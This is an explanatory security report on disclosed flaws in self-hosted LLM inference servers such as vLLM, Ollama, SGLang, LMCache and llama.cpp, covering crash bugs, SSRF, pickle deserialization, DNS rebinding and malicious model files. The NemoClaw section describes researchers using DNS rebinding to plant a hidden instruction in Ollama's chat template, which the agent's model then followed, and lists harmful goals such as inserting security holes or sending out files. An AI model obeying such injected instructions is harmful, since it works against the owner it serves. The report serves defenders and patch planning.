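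Some images cause a crash without using much memory. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-22773* (2026) describes a one-pixel image that stops servers running Idefics3 vision models, because the code misreads its dimensions. The flaw affects versions from 0.6.4 until 0.12.0. With the DeepSeek-OCR models, an ordinary picture could stop the server if its pixel values added up to exactly zero after scaling. The code took the zero to mean there was no image, and a later step failed. vuln.today reports that the project reproduced this bug from request to crash, and that version 0.32.0 fixes it. An owner could trigger it by accident.

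The most serious media flaw is CVE-2026-22778, which could let a stranger run commands on the server. It combines two bugs. First, when Pillow could not read an image, vLLM returned the error message to the client, and the message contained a memory address. Operating systems place a program's memory at random positions so that attackers cannot predict them. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-22778*, the leaked address reduced the number of possibilities from 4 billion to about eight. Second, a JPEG 2000 decoder in the video libraries that vLLM uses could write past the end of its memory. An attacker could use the leaked address to aim that write.

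GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 9.8 and lists versions from 0.8.3 until 0.14.1 as affected, but only if they serve a video model. The attacker sends a link to a malicious video. Requiring an API key does not prevent the attack, because one endpoint processes the payload before the server checks the key. The developers' fix removed memory addresses from error messages but missed some newer code. According to GitLab, that code kept leaking the addresses through endpoints that accept requests in Anthropic's format.

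A later flaw (CVE-2026-115915) let an image file determine which decoder vLLM used. Until version 0.32.0, vLLM ignored the declared file type, so a file labelled as PNG could be passed to Ghostscript, a program that interprets the PostScript language. On a machine with an outdated Ghostscript, this can lead to command execution. The evidence is weaker here because the researchers ran a command by calling vLLM's image loader directly, and traced the path from a web request only by reading the code.

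On a server that only its owner can use, the memory and crash bugs force a restart. The bugs that let an attacker run code are worth patching even there, since the attacker doesn't need access to the network port if the owner opens a malicious file.

### Web addresses in requests

vLLM has a batch runner that processes a file of prepared requests. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-34753* (2026), its function for downloading media accepted any web address without checking it. Anyone who controlled the batch input could therefore make the server connect to internal services, including a cloud provider's metadata service. That person might be a colleague, or a customer whose requests a company collects and processes overnight.

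OSV's *CVE-2026-34753* (2026) gives this flaw a severity score of 5.4. It affects versions from 0.16.0 until 0.19.0, which fixes it. The score is based on a small loss of confidentiality, but the loss would be much greater if the metadata service gave out access keys.

The chat endpoint has had its own series of SSRF flaws. vLLM let operators list the domains the server may download from, but one library checked the address and another made the connection. The two libraries read some unusual addresses differently, so the server could contact a different host from the one the check had approved. vLLM's developers fixed one such disagreement in 0.14.1. The Nixpkgs security tracker records a second, which got around that fix and lasted until 0.17.0. GitLab lists another advisory for a model-specific image loader that skipped the check. Operators would do well to also block the server's outgoing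 connections to internal addresses at the firewall, which works however the software reads an address.

Server-side request forgery (SSRF) is of little concern on a local-only server when the owner types in the addresses. A laptop has no cloud metadata service, and the owner can already visit those addresses directly. The risk arises if an application copies addresses from web pages or documents into its requests. An outsider could then use the model server to contact a router or another program on the home network.

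### Sampling settings and output grammars

Flaws in the sampling step often have the same cause as the embeddings flaw, which is that the server uses a position without checking it. vLLM stores the scores for the possible next tokens in one array. If a request sets a minimum answer length, vLLM overwrites the scores of the tokens that would end the answer early, to suppress them. The sender can specify those tokens by number. Until version 0.29.0, vLLM checked only that each was a whole number, not that it existed in the model's vocabulary. A number outside the array caused a GPU error that stopped the engine for all users until a restart, according to vuln.today, which lists the flaw as CVE-2026-100654.

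Servers process requests in batches, so such errors can also affect other users' answers. In vLLM up to 0.29.0, a list of forbidden words could make the server write beyond the sender's row of scores and change another user's output. The flaw affected only models whose tokenisers contain extra tokens, typically for audio or images. GitLab also lists a flaw in which an integer overflow could give the last request in a batch part or all of the first user's answer. Neither description shows that an attacker could choose the victim, but a business that sells access to competing customers would have to take even an accidental leak seriously.

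A sender can also require the answer to match a regular expression, a pattern that describes permitted text. The server compiles the pattern into an automaton, a set of states that determines which tokens may come next. If n of the pattern's states can be active at once, the automaton may need a separate state for each combination, up to 2ⁿ in total, or about a billion when n is 30. Before version 0.24.0, vLLM put no time limit on this compilation. According to the Nixpkgs security tracker, a single request could occupy a worker indefinitely (CVE-2026-55574). The sender needed no login unless the operator required one. The fix covered two of vLLM's grammar compilers, and a later advisory reported that a third still had no time limit.

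The sampling flaws that affect other users don't matter on a server with one user. A hostile pattern could still reach that server if the owner has installed a tool from an outside supplier, because tool definitions can contain patterns. A 2025 advisory describes a malformed pattern in a tool definition that crashed the worker. Such a pattern would probably freeze or crash the owner's program without causing data loss.

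### Tool-call parsers

Model output is untrusted input to tool-call parsers, because anyone who writes the prompt, or a document inside it, can influence it.

CVE-2026-103241 affects vLLM's parser for Gemma 4 models. Function calls can contain nested lists, and the parser calls itself for each new level, using more of a limited memory area called the stack each time. The parser did not limit the depth, so text with enough nested brackets exhausted the stack and crashed the worker. An attacker only needs to get such text to the parser, but gains neither data nor control of the server. vuln.today lists versions up to 0.26.0 as affected but places the fix in 0.29.1rc0, a pre-release. The status of the versions in between is unclear, so 0.30.0 or later is the safer choice.

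An earlier flaw, from 2025, was in a parser that used a complicated regular expression to find function calls. Certain text made the search so slow that the service could become unavailable.

An attacker may be able to exploit these flaws even if only the owner can connect to the server. If the owner asks for a summary of a malicious web page, the page may cause the model to write the text that crashes the parser. This is less reliable than sending the text directly, since the model may not write it.

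### Evidence of use

A disclosed flaw shows that an attack is possible under certain conditions, not that anyone has carried one out. The assessments attached to three of MITRE's CVE records list exploitation as "none": *CVE-2025-62164* for the embeddings flaw, the record for the video flaw, and *CVE-2026-34753* for the batch flaw. But the assessors recorded these verdicts within days of publication, and in less than 24 hours for the video flaw. vuln.today has since labelled the video flaw as having public demonstration code.

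Forecasts of exploitation are also low. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days. vuln.today lists EPSS scores of 0.1% for the video flaw, despite its severity score of 9.8, and 0.3% for the Nemotron-VL flaw. However, attacks on private servers may leave few traces. If a server runs out of memory, for example, its owner may restart it without looking for the request that caused the problem.

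The number of CVEs also doesn't show which program is safest. vLLM's developers publish advisories for many bugs that can only crash the server, while llama.cpp's maintainers exclude denial of service from their definition of a vulnerability. A long list may reflect careful reporting and intensive searching as much as bad code. Evidence that attackers act on such disclosures has to come from recorded traffic, which has already captured the exploitation of a flaw in LMDeploy, another model server.

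## Disclosed flaws in management endpoints and internal connections

People who chat with a model don't need to install models on the server or connect to the ports its processes use to exchange data. An attacker who targets the management endpoints or internal ports has network access that the operator never meant to give. The attacker might be a stranger who has found an exposed server, someone controlling malware on a colleague's laptop, or a customer whose program runs in the same cluster. Attackers often need no password, because developers who declare internal ports trusted seldom require a login on them.

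Ollama serves chat and model management on the same port, so anyone the owner allows to chat can also add and delete models. The possible attackers therefore include permitted users as well as intruders.

### Ollama's create, pull and push functions

Ollama's pull, create and push functions download, build and upload models. The client can choose the files and the registry, so a stranger who reaches these functions can make the server read malicious data and contact malicious addresses.

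Probllama (CVE-2024-37032) was a flaw in how Ollama pulled models. During a pull, the registry sends a list of the model's files, each with a digest, a fingerprint of 64 hexadecimal digits. Ollama used the digest to decide where to store the file. According to Wiz's *CVE-2024-37032*, it did not check the digest's format properly, so the text could instead contain "../", the notation for moving up one folder. An attacker who ran a registry could therefore place a file outside the model folder, and a file in the right place can make the computer run the attacker's code. Ollama's developers fixed the flaw in version 0.1.34, which BeyondMachines dates to 7 May 2024. It now threatens only servers last updated more than two years ago.

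Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482) combines Ollama's create and push endpoints. A model file in the GGUF format records the start and length of each block of weights. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) explains that Ollama accepted files that declared more data than they contained. When Ollama quantised such a file, converting its weights to a more compact number format, it read past the end of the file's data into neighbouring memory and wrote what it found into the new model as weights. The attacker could then push that model to their own registry and extract the memory from it. Cyera, which discovered the flaw, says in its advisory *Bleeding Llama* (2026) that the whole attack takes three requests, and rates its severity at 9.1.

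According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482*, the memory may hold environment variables, API keys, system prompts and users' conversations. Environment variables are settings that the operating system passes to a program, and many operators store keys for other services in them. The damage can therefore spread beyond the model server, even though the flaw does not let the attacker run code. On a shared internal server, the conversations may belong to anyone who was using the model at the time. The attack leaves an unfamiliar model behind, but the attacker can remove it with Ollama's delete function.

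Ollama's developers released the fix in version 0.17.1 on 25 February 2026, 69 days before Cyera disclosed the flaw on 5 May (NewMaxx, *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE*, 2026). Owners who install every update were safe before the disclosure, but those who wait for a CVE had no reason to hurry. During those weeks, anyone who studied Ollama's public code could have worked out what the new check was for. The gap is hard to see in the databases because INCIBE gives 4 May as the publication date, while Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-36799* (2026) gives 25 February, the day of the release.

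The pull function also has a server-side request forgery (SSRF) flaw, CVE-2026-5530: a client who can control where the server connects can direct it to internal addresses. Even if the server returns only an error, the type of error or the delay may reveal whether a machine exists at a given address.

A reverse proxy that forwards only the chat endpoints would keep outsiders from reaching any of these flaws, including undiscovered ones. Blocking outgoing connections to unknown registries would also close the route that attackers exploiting Bleeding Llama use to send out stolen memory.

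### How a Python object can carry code

A server's scheduling process sends instructions to the processes on the GPUs. These instructions start as Python objects, which are bundles of values linked by memory addresses. The addresses aren't valid in another process, so the sender converts each object to bytes and the receiver rebuilds it. Many servers do the conversion with pickle, a format built into Python, and send the bytes with ZeroMQ, a library for passing messages between processes on one machine or across a network.

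A pickle is a series of instructions for rebuilding Python objects, such as creating a list, inserting a number, or calling a named function with certain arguments. Honest senders need function calls because Python can rebuild some objects only that way. However, the receiver calls whichever function the sender names, including functions that start other programs. Anyone who can deliver a message to the port can therefore run commands with all the rights of the receiving process.

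Checking an object after pickle has rebuilt it does not help, because the harm occurs during the rebuilding. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-76850 Detail*, LMDeploy, a model server from the InternLM project, checked that a message was of the expected type only after pickle had rebuilt it.

There are two common repairs. Developers can switch to a format such as JSON or MessagePack, which in its basic form describes only plain data such as numbers, text and lists. A hostile message can then contain wrong values but no function calls. Or they can keep pickle and require a code that proves who sent the message m:

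tag = HMAC(k, m)

HMAC is a standard function that computes a fingerprint from a message and a secret key. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if the fingerprints differ, before pickle deserializes it. This blocks attackers who don't have the key, but an attacker who takes over one machine in the cluster gets the key too and can sign messages to the others.

### How copied code spread the flaw

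In 2024, researchers at Oligo Security found that Meta's Llama Stack, a framework for building applications on Meta's models, accepted pickled objects over ZeroMQ from anyone who could connect. It used a ZeroMQ function that receives and unpickles a message in one step, so programmers couldn't inspect the bytes first. Meta replaced pickle with JSON that October. The Hacker News (2025) gives two severity scores for this flaw (CVE-2024-50050), 6.3 and 9.3, so assessors disagreed about how serious it was.

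Oligo then found nearly identical code in vLLM, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, SGLang (another server for many users) and Modular's Max Server. Its researchers published the full account in November 2025, naming the pattern ShadowMQ and attributing its spread to copying. The evidence is clearest for SGLang, where the vulnerable file opens with a comment that it was adapted from vLLM. Modular's developers had borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. Oligo recorded demonstrations of code execution on TensorRT-LLM and Max Server, which show that the flaw can be exploited on those two.

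In response, NVIDIA added HMAC checks, and Modular switched to MessagePack. vLLM's developers had already written a new engine without the flaw and made it the default. SGLang's maintainers accepted the analysis but, according to Oligo, only partly fixed the code. Microsoft's research server Sarathi-Serve remained vulnerable.

The vLLM flaw puts fewer servers at risk than the word "critical" in Oligo's account suggests. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026), it affects only installations that use the old engine, which has been off by default since version 0.8.0, and split one model across several machines. OSV's score is lower, at 8.0, because it is based on an attacker who is on the adjacent network and already has some privileges.

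Other vLLM flaws could leave a port open without the operator's knowledge. Corgea's *vLLM Allows Remote Code Execution via Mooncake Integration* describes a flaw in an optional link to Mooncake, a system that moves KV caches between machines. The link unpickled the data it received and listened on every network interface, and operators had no setting to restrict it to a private network. In another vLLM component, operators could enter a private address, but PyTorch used that address only for outgoing connections and still listened on every interface. PyTorch's developers called this behaviour intentional, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567*, so vLLM's developers had to work around it. Even an operator who followed the documentation exactly could have had an open port, which a check of the machine's listening ports would have revealed.

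The pattern kept appearing in 2026:

- In February, Aqua Security's *CVE-2026-26220* (2026) recorded it in LightLLM, which received the pickles over WebSocket, a protocol better known from web pages, instead of ZeroMQ.
- In March, Orca Security reported two flaws in SGLang, both rated 9.8. The affected ports listened on all interfaces, but only if the operator had turned on multimodal generation or disaggregation, which has some machines read prompts and others write the answers. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates disclosures, lists 0.5.10 as the fixed version.
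- In April, OSV's *CVE-2026-26210* (2026) described the same combination of pickle, ZeroMQ and an open port in KTransformers, up to version 0.5.3.
- In July, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026) added another optional SGLang feature to the list.

Copying may not explain all of these flaws. LightLLM uses WebSocket, which suggests that its developers could have reached the same design independently because pickle is the easiest way to send a Python object. If so, searching for copied files will miss some cases, and searching for every place where a server unpickles network data would work better.

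LMDeploy's flaw, published in August, differs in that an attacker could exploit it without reaching the internal port, so a firewall blocking that port would not stop the attack. HOL's *CVE-2026-76850* explains that a client could send an ordinary web request telling the server which other machine to connect to for its internal messages. The server would then connect to the attacker's machine and unpickle what came back. The request needed an API key only if the operator had set one. The flaw affects only servers running in the optional disaggregated mode, and LMDeploy's developers fixed it in version 0.16.0. Operators who cannot update can block outgoing connections from the server to unknown machines.

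### The flaw in LMCache

LMCache is an add-on that stores KV caches outside the model server so that several copies of vLLM can share them. In its multiprocess mode, the cache runs as a separate program that receives messages from the vLLM processes over ZeroMQ. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) describes how an attacker could run commands without logging in by sending one such message (CVE-2026-105192). Most of the traffic used MessagePack, but LMCache's developers had added a special message type that contained a pickle. The program unpacked the pickle while still reading the message, before any check on whether that type was allowed there. Switching to a safer format therefore doesn't protect a program if its developers leave a way to embed pickles in it.

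By default, the program listens only on the loopback address. LMCache's own example for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines, made it listen on every interface, so operators who copied the example got the dangerous setting without choosing it. The project's official containers also ran the program as root, the account with full rights. Root access inside a container makes breaking out easier and gives full access to whatever the operator has made available to the container, though it does not automatically give control of the whole machine. LMCache does not open the port when it runs inside a single vLLM process.

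The security company JFrog disclosed the flaw on 7 October 2026, when no fix existed. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), a record dated 16 October, lists version 0.5.6 as the fixed release. LMCache's developers removed pickle, allowed only a fixed list of message types, changed the example back to the loopback address and stopped running the containers as root. They also changed the message format, so operators should plan to update all machines that share a cache at the same time. The vulnerable code first shipped in October 2025, a month before Oligo published its account of ShadowMQ, and remained for about a year.

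Updating does not show whether someone has already exploited the flaw, and JFrog offered no way to check. An operator whose port was open to a wide network should at least replace the keys stored on that machine. A single GitHub account posted six further reports about LMCache, alleging among other things that outsiders could read cached data belonging to different customers. The maintainers had not confirmed these reports when The Hacker News covered them, so they are a reason to isolate the cache but not yet evidence of a leak.

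Adding LMCache also gave ordinary users a new way to crash vLLM. The salt that keeps different users' cache entries apart is a field in the request. Before vLLM 0.30.0, a malformed salt could stop an engine connected to LMCache in multiprocess mode (CVE-2026-105756), though the bug does not let the sender run code.

### Memory addresses in llama.cpp's RPC server

llama.cpp is written in C++ and does not use pickle, yet its component for spreading a model over several machines has a similar weakness. The component, known as the RPC server (for remote procedure call), lets one computer tell another to store tensors and calculate with them. The instructions refer to places in the receiving computer's memory, so the receiver must check each one. If a buffer starts at address b and is L bytes long, writing s bytes at address d is safe only when

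b ≤ d and d + s ≤ b + L.

VulnCheck disclosed a flaw on 26 November 2026 (CVE-2026-137567) in which the server skipped its check if the destination tensor had zero elements, but still carried out the copy. According to the official description, reproduced in ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026), the attacker first asks the server for the starting address of its buffer, which the protocol allows, and then gives a destination address before it. This can crash the server or let the attacker run code on it. Randomising memory positions offers little protection because the server gives out its addresses on request.

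*Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) lists builds b11450 to b12657 as affected and b12658, released on 24 November, as the fix. The flaw affects only computers that run the RPC server, not those that run llama-server alone. Faisal found no reports of exploitation and no public exploit. This offers little reassurance so soon after disclosure, especially because people mostly run the RPC server on internal networks, where few researchers have sensors.

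Updating fixes this flaw, but the component has had several like it. Tenable's *CVE-2026-34159* reports that an earlier version skipped all its checks when one field of a tensor was zero. llama.cpp's developers fixed that in b8492. Another flaw, fixed in b8585 according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-39909* (2026), let an attacker store a calculation, free the memory it referred to, and run it again on data of their choosing. A third report argued that the b8492 fix still left other fields unchecked, but the project's tracker closed it automatically because nobody had responded, according to Intruder's *CVE-2026-78147* (2026). Each fix adds a missing check, but the client still supplies the addresses, and llama.cpp's documentation calls the component "fragile and insecure". Operators would be wise to assume that more such flaws exist and to give the RPC port its own network.

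### Default or optional, open or closed

| Flaw | When the code is active | Who can connect by default | Login | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama, Bleeding Llama | Always | Programs on the same computer | None | 0.17.1 |
| vLLM, old engine | One model split across several machines | Machines on the cluster's network | None | Newer engine, default since 0.8.0 |
| SGLang, March 2026 | Optional features | Any machine that can reach the server | None | 0.5.10 |
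| LMDeploy | Optional disaggregated mode | The server connects to an address the client names | Only if API keys are set | 0.16.0 |
| LMCache | Optional multiprocess mode | Programs on the same computer, but any machine under the old Kubernetes example | None | 0.5.6 |
| llama.cpp, RPC server | Only if the operator starts it | Other machines, in its intended use | None | b12658 |

The severity scores do not follow this table. SGLang's flaws score 9.8 and Ollama's Bleeding Llama scores 9.1, but Ollama's vulnerable code was active in every installation, while most people who run SGLang may never have turned on the affected features. An operator can learn more by checking whether the feature is on and which machines can connect to it than by looking at the score.

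The answer to the second question is worst on a flat network, where any machine can connect to any other. Many offices have one, because it is simple to run. Suppose a company's GPU server has one of these ports open, n other machines can reach it, and each has a probability p of falling to an attacker within a year. If infections are independent, the chance that at least one attacker gets within reach is

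1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each of 200 office computers has a 1% chance of being infected (p = 1%), the chance that at least one is infected is 87%. If a firewall admits only the four machines that share the model, that chance falls to 4%. The 1% is only illustrative, and real infections tend to spread from one machine to the next, but the number of machines clearly matters a great deal. JFrog likewise advised that a firewall reduces the risk to LMCache but doesn't remove it, because any machine still allowed to connect can run code.

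An attacker who can reach LMCache or SGLang needs only one message to take control of the process that holds the model's data, and often gains the keys and files that the operator gave that process. Bleeding Llama gives an attacker on the same network less because it only discloses memory, but one leaked key may be enough to get into other systems.

A local-only server avoids nearly all the flaws in internal connections, because a person with one computer has no reason to turn on features for sharing a model between machines. The remaining flaws do not depend on the network. One SGLang flaw (CVE-2026-3989) is in a tool that replays crash reports, which also uses pickle, so a developer who opens a malicious report runs the attacker's code even with every port closed. On a computer with several accounts, one user could still use the LMCache flaw to take over another user's process. Ollama's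 management endpoints are always active, so an unpatched copy is exposed to any local program that can connect, and to any web page that can get requests past the browser's restrictions.

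## Demonstrations against servers that only their owner uses

A model server that runs on its owner's laptop, listens only on the loopback address and is shared with nobody can still be attacked through the owner's browser and applications, which can connect to it and which handle material that strangers wrote. Outsiders cannot connect to it directly unless they already have malware running under the owner's account. In SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia NemoClaw flaw let attackers poison the model* (2026), Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck distinguishes two ideas that owners often confuse: "Local describes where the model runs," but "Private describes who can reach it."

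A stranger's input can reach the server through a web page the owner visits, a model file the owner downloads, or a document that an application passes to the model. Each route requires only an ordinary action by the owner.

### How a web page gets past the same-origin rule

Many web pages contain scripts, small programs that run in the visitor's browser. Under the browser's same-origin rule, a script can freely read replies only from its own page's origin, meaning the combination of protocol, host name and port. A public website and a model server on the visitor's computer have different origins. The browser therefore lets the website's script read the server's reply only if the server has listed that website as trusted through cross-origin resource sharing (CORS).

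The rule restricts reading replies more than sending requests. Duma's thesis on local language model tools, *Private by Design or Exposed by Default*, describes two ways for a website to use a local server. The first is a direct cross-origin request, in which the page sends a simple request but doesn't get the reply. This is enough if the request itself changes something. The second is DNS rebinding, which also gets the page the reply.

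DNS, the domain name system, translates host names into numerical addresses. The same-origin rule compares the names and ignores the addresses. van Ieperen (2026), in *Local Network Access Standard*, explains how an attacker uses this:

1. The victim opens a page on the attacker's domain. The attacker's DNS server gives the address of an ordinary public web server.
2. That answer expires almost at once, so the browser soon has to look the name up again.
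3. The page's script sends a second request to the same name, and this time the attacker's DNS server answers with an address on the victim's own computer or network.
4. The browser connects to the local program. The protocol, name and port have not changed, so it lets the script read the reply.

Because the port is part of the origin, the attacker has to serve the page on the local program's port, which is 11434 for Ollama. The attacker needs no access to the victim's network or DNS settings. *State of DNS Rebinding in 2023* (Meyer, 2023) traces forms of the attack back to 1996. In 2017 the researcher Tavis Ormandy found that a web page could use the attack to run code through Transmission, a file-sharing program.

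A server can defend against rebinding by checking the Host header, which contains the hostname from the URL the browser requested. After rebinding, the header still contains the attacker's domain, and the script cannot change it. A local server that accepts only names such as localhost and 127.0.0.1 therefore refuses the request.

Requiring a login also helps. The browser stores login sessions under the name of the site they belong to, so it does not add the victim's session to a request for the attacker's domain, as GitHub's *DNS rebinding attacks explained* points out. The page's requests therefore reach the local server without a login. Corona's link attack on llama-server got past the API key only because the link opened the server's real address, where the browser had stored the key.

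### The 2024 flaw in Ollama

Ollama was vulnerable to DNS rebinding until March 2024. Doussot (2024), of the security company NCC Group, showed in *Technical Advisory* that a web page could use this attack to take control of an Ollama server that listened only on the loopback address (CVE-2024-28224). Rebinding took as little as three seconds. Doussot then used the page to steal files. Ollama let a client include a file from the computer in a new model without checking the file's contents. The page could have Ollama build such a model and upload it to the attacker's registry, which gave the attacker any file that Ollama had permission to read.

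Ollama's developers put a fix in the public code on 8 March, the day they received the report, and released it in version 0.1.29 on 14 March. NCC Group published the advisory on 8 April, after Ollama asked about a later date so that more users could update first. The flaw now affects only very old installations, but the Host check that the developers added in response remains.

Doussot also noted that the attack would work in the same way against a program that collects web pages with a headless browser, which has no window but still executes scripts. The program would have to open the attacker's page on a machine that also ran Ollama.

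### NVIDIA NemoClaw

NVIDIA's NemoClaw accidentally switched off the Host check that protects the server. NVIDIA released NemoClaw in March 2026 as a safer way to run OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out tasks with the tools its owner connects. The agent runs inside OpenShell, a sandbox that restricts which files, programs and network addresses it can use. NemoClaw can connect the agent to a model on the developer's own computer through Ollama. On 25 August 2026, Itach and Luz (2026) disclosed in *Drive-By Agent Hijacking*, their research for Oasis Security, that one visit to a web page could give a stranger full control of that Ollama server (CVE-2026-65105).

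NemoClaw started Ollama with the address 0.0.0.0, which made it listen on every network interface, because OpenShell puts the agent in a Docker container that cannot reach the host computer's loopback address. The installer's message still gave the address as localhost, so users had little reason to suspect that other devices on the network could connect without a login.

Ollama also skips the Host check when it listens on any address other than loopback. That leaves only its check on trusted websites, which compares the Host header with the Origin header (the site a script came from). If the two match, Ollama treats the request as coming from its own site. After DNS rebinding, both headers contain the attacker's domain, so they match.

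A home router or office firewall does not prevent this attack, because the browser makes the connection from inside the network. People who have never used NemoClaw have the same weakness if they set Ollama to 0.0.0.0 to use it from a phone. That setting turns off the Host check, so they depend on the browser to stop web pages from reaching the server.

Once the researchers' page had rebound the domain, it could use every endpoint. It could run prompts on the victim's GPU, delete models, fill the disk with downloads, and read the computer's name and the system prompts stored with each model. Itach and Luz thought the most serious outcome was a hidden change to the model, and they tried two ways of making one.

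The first attempt stored a hostile system prompt with the model. This works on someone who chats with Ollama directly, but OpenClaw sends its own system prompt with each request, which replaces the stored one. The second attempt changed the chat template, which turns the list of messages into the text that the model reads. The page fetched the existing template, inserted an instruction that would appear after every system message, and saved the result under the same model name. Ollama applies the template after receiving the client's messages, so the model received OpenClaw's prompt with the attacker's instruction attached. Starting a new conversation did not remove the instruction.

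In the recorded demonstration, Itach and Luz asked the agent a question, opened the malicious page in a browser, and asked the same question again. The second answer contained a marker that the hidden instruction had requested, which shows that the model received and followed the instruction. Itach and Luz also list more harmful instructions, such as adding security holes to code, hiding warnings or sending files to an outside address. They did not test these in the demonstration, and the results would depend on the model and the agent's permissions.

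They describe the change as invisible to the user, and it does not show in the model's name, its size or the conversation. However, Ollama sends a model's template to any client that requests it, so an owner who had kept a copy of the original could find the change by comparing the two. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) recommends keeping such copies, but few individuals are likely to check their templates this way without a tool that makes the comparison for them.

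OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-65105* (2026) reproduces NVIDIA's score of 8.1, which assumes an attacker on the adjacent network who needs no action from the victim and causes no loss of integrity. Those assumptions fit somebody on the same Wi-Fi who reads data or crashes the server, but not a remote web page that rewrites a model. The flaw would score 8.8 if it were rated as an attack through a web page with a high loss of integrity. The scores are close, but a reader who sees "adjacent network" could wrongly conclude that a laptop at home is safe.

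The sources also disagree about which versions are safe. NVIDIA lists NemoClaw for Linux as affected up to 0.0.25 and fixed in 0.0.25, so eSecurity Planet advises checking for the specific code change. Luz told The Hacker News that version 0.0.35 fixed the problem on macOS and Linux (*A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw*, 2026). Cross reports that version 0.0.106 also refuses to start its proxy if Ollama listens beyond loopback (*NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Exposes Ollama to Persistent Attack*, 2026). Users can avoid the uncertainty by installing that version or a later one.

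The repaired design depends on the platform. NVIDIA's *Use a Local Inference Server* and The Hacker News describe three arrangements:

- On macOS and ordinary Linux, Ollama stays on the loopback address. The container reaches it through a proxy that demands a random 24-byte token for everything except the list of installed models.
- If Ollama runs inside WSL, the Linux environment within Windows, Docker Desktop gives the container a path to the loopback address, and NemoClaw uses no proxy.
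- If Ollama runs on Windows itself, NemoClaw still makes it listen on every interface without a login. Luz said that users of this arrangement had received a warning but no fix.

### Permission prompts in browsers

Browser developers have started to block this route. In June 2025, Chrome (2025) announced a permission prompt for websites that try to contact the visitor's local network. Chromium's *Intent to Extend Experiment* confirms that Chrome 142 introduced the restriction, which covers requests from public websites to loopback addresses and other local devices. Visualware reports that Chrome 142 came out in October 2025 and that Chrome 147 extended the prompt to WebSockets, a type of long-lived connection, in April 2026. Edge, Brave and Opera use the same browser code and have the same restrictions.

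Firefox followed in July 2026, when Mozilla turned on the new permission for all users in Firefox 153. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (Mozilla, 2026) describes the permission, and a test version of Firefox 154 extended it to WebSockets (Mozilla, 2026). Safari was further behind. On 21 July, Gower (2026) was still proposing the basic check for Safari's engine in *Add the Local Network Access check algorithm and a NetworkProcess-resident permission stub*.

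These restrictions should block the usual attack on Ollama instead of asking the user for permission. The attacker's page has to use the same protocol as the local server, and Ollama uses unencrypted HTTP, so the page must be unencrypted too. According to MDN's *Local network access*, a reference page for web developers, local requests from unencrypted pages fail without a prompt. Van Ieperen evaluated the restrictions in February 2026 and judged them effective against traditional DNS rebinding.

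Luz said that the researchers had tested the full NemoClaw attack on macOS with Firefox. NVIDIA reserved the CVE number on 21 July, which suggests that the researchers had done the work before most Firefox users had the new protection. The attack may fail in a current version of Firefox, although Ollama would still be open to devices on the same network.

Chromium's *Intent to Ship* notes that Chrome does not apply the restrictions when a whole tab or window moves to a new address. When van Ieperen's study was nearly finished, other researchers published a form of rebinding that uses this gap. It opens a new window, so a victim is more likely to notice it, and van Ieperen had not tested whether it works. Bugs can also let a page evade the restrictions. Red Hat Bugzilla's *CVE-2026-5881 chromium-browser* (2026) records one in Chrome before version 147.

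Where the browser does ask for permission, the protection depends on the visitor's answer. Van Ieperen crawled 45,000 popular websites and found 73 attempts to contact the local computer or network. Most came from scripts that look for automated visitors, code that developers had forgotten to remove, or sites communicating with their own desktop applications. People who see a technical question on harmless sites may start clicking "allow" out of habit. An owner who uses a website as the front end for a local model has a legitimate reason to allow access, but then has to trust everything on that site.

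### What a model file contains

The owner deliberately loads a downloaded model into the server, so the model does not have to get past the browser. GGUF, the format that llama.cpp and Ollama use, starts with a header that gives the number of metadata entries and tensors in the file. The metadata follows, including the tokeniser's vocabulary and usually the chat template. A directory then lists the name, dimensions, number format and position of each tensor, and the weights are at the end.

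The program that reads the file, called a parser, uses these numbers to decide how much memory to reserve and where to copy data. For a tensor with dimensions d₁ to dₖ and b bytes per number, it needs

size = d₁ × d₂ × … × dₖ × b.

A 64-bit integer can only hold values below 2⁶⁴. Someone making a file can choose dimensions of 2³¹, 2³¹ and 4 with one byte per number, so that the product is exactly 2⁶⁴, which wraps round to zero. A parser that doesn't check for this would reserve no memory but might still copy the data, overwriting whatever else was stored there.

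In *LIMA*, presented at the security conference WOOT in 2026, Sen, Longoria and Liu call this route the "local inference framework–model attack surface", or LIMA. They define it as the flaws that arise when a program loads a model file from elsewhere and values in the file affect parsing, memory allocation or set-up before anyone sends a prompt. The definition excludes models whose weights make them behave badly. A file can pass every test of the model's behaviour and still contain an attack on the program that opens it. Sen and colleagues say that the scanners on public model repositories mostly look for dangerous code or behaviour and can miss a false length in a header.

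They collected 60 disclosed flaws in four programs from the US vulnerability database and sorted them by cause:

| Program | Disclosed flaws | Flaws triggered by model files |
|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp | 15 | 12 |
| Ollama | 15 | 11 |
| vLLM | 25 | 2 |
| LocalAI | 5 | 0 |

Across all four programs, 42% of the flaws came from model files. The share is 77% for llama.cpp and Ollama, the programs people most often run for themselves, and 8% for vLLM. By this count, where a model came from is a bigger concern for a person with a private server than malicious requests. The figures are only a rough guide, since the number of published flaws also depends on how much each project reports.

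Sen and colleagues built LIMABench, a collection of test environments that reproduces 58 of the 60 flaws, so that others could repeat the work. Earlier reporters had published working demonstrations for 36 of the 60, and the team wrote the other 24. One flaw they could not reproduce requires several customers on the same server.

LIMAScan checks programs for known kinds of mistakes that nobody has reported in them. It starts a server in a container, loads a malformed file or sends a malformed request, then checks whether the server has crashed, recorded an internal failure or revealed private data. It ran 33 tests on four programs in about four minutes and found 13 publicly known flaws and seven new ones.

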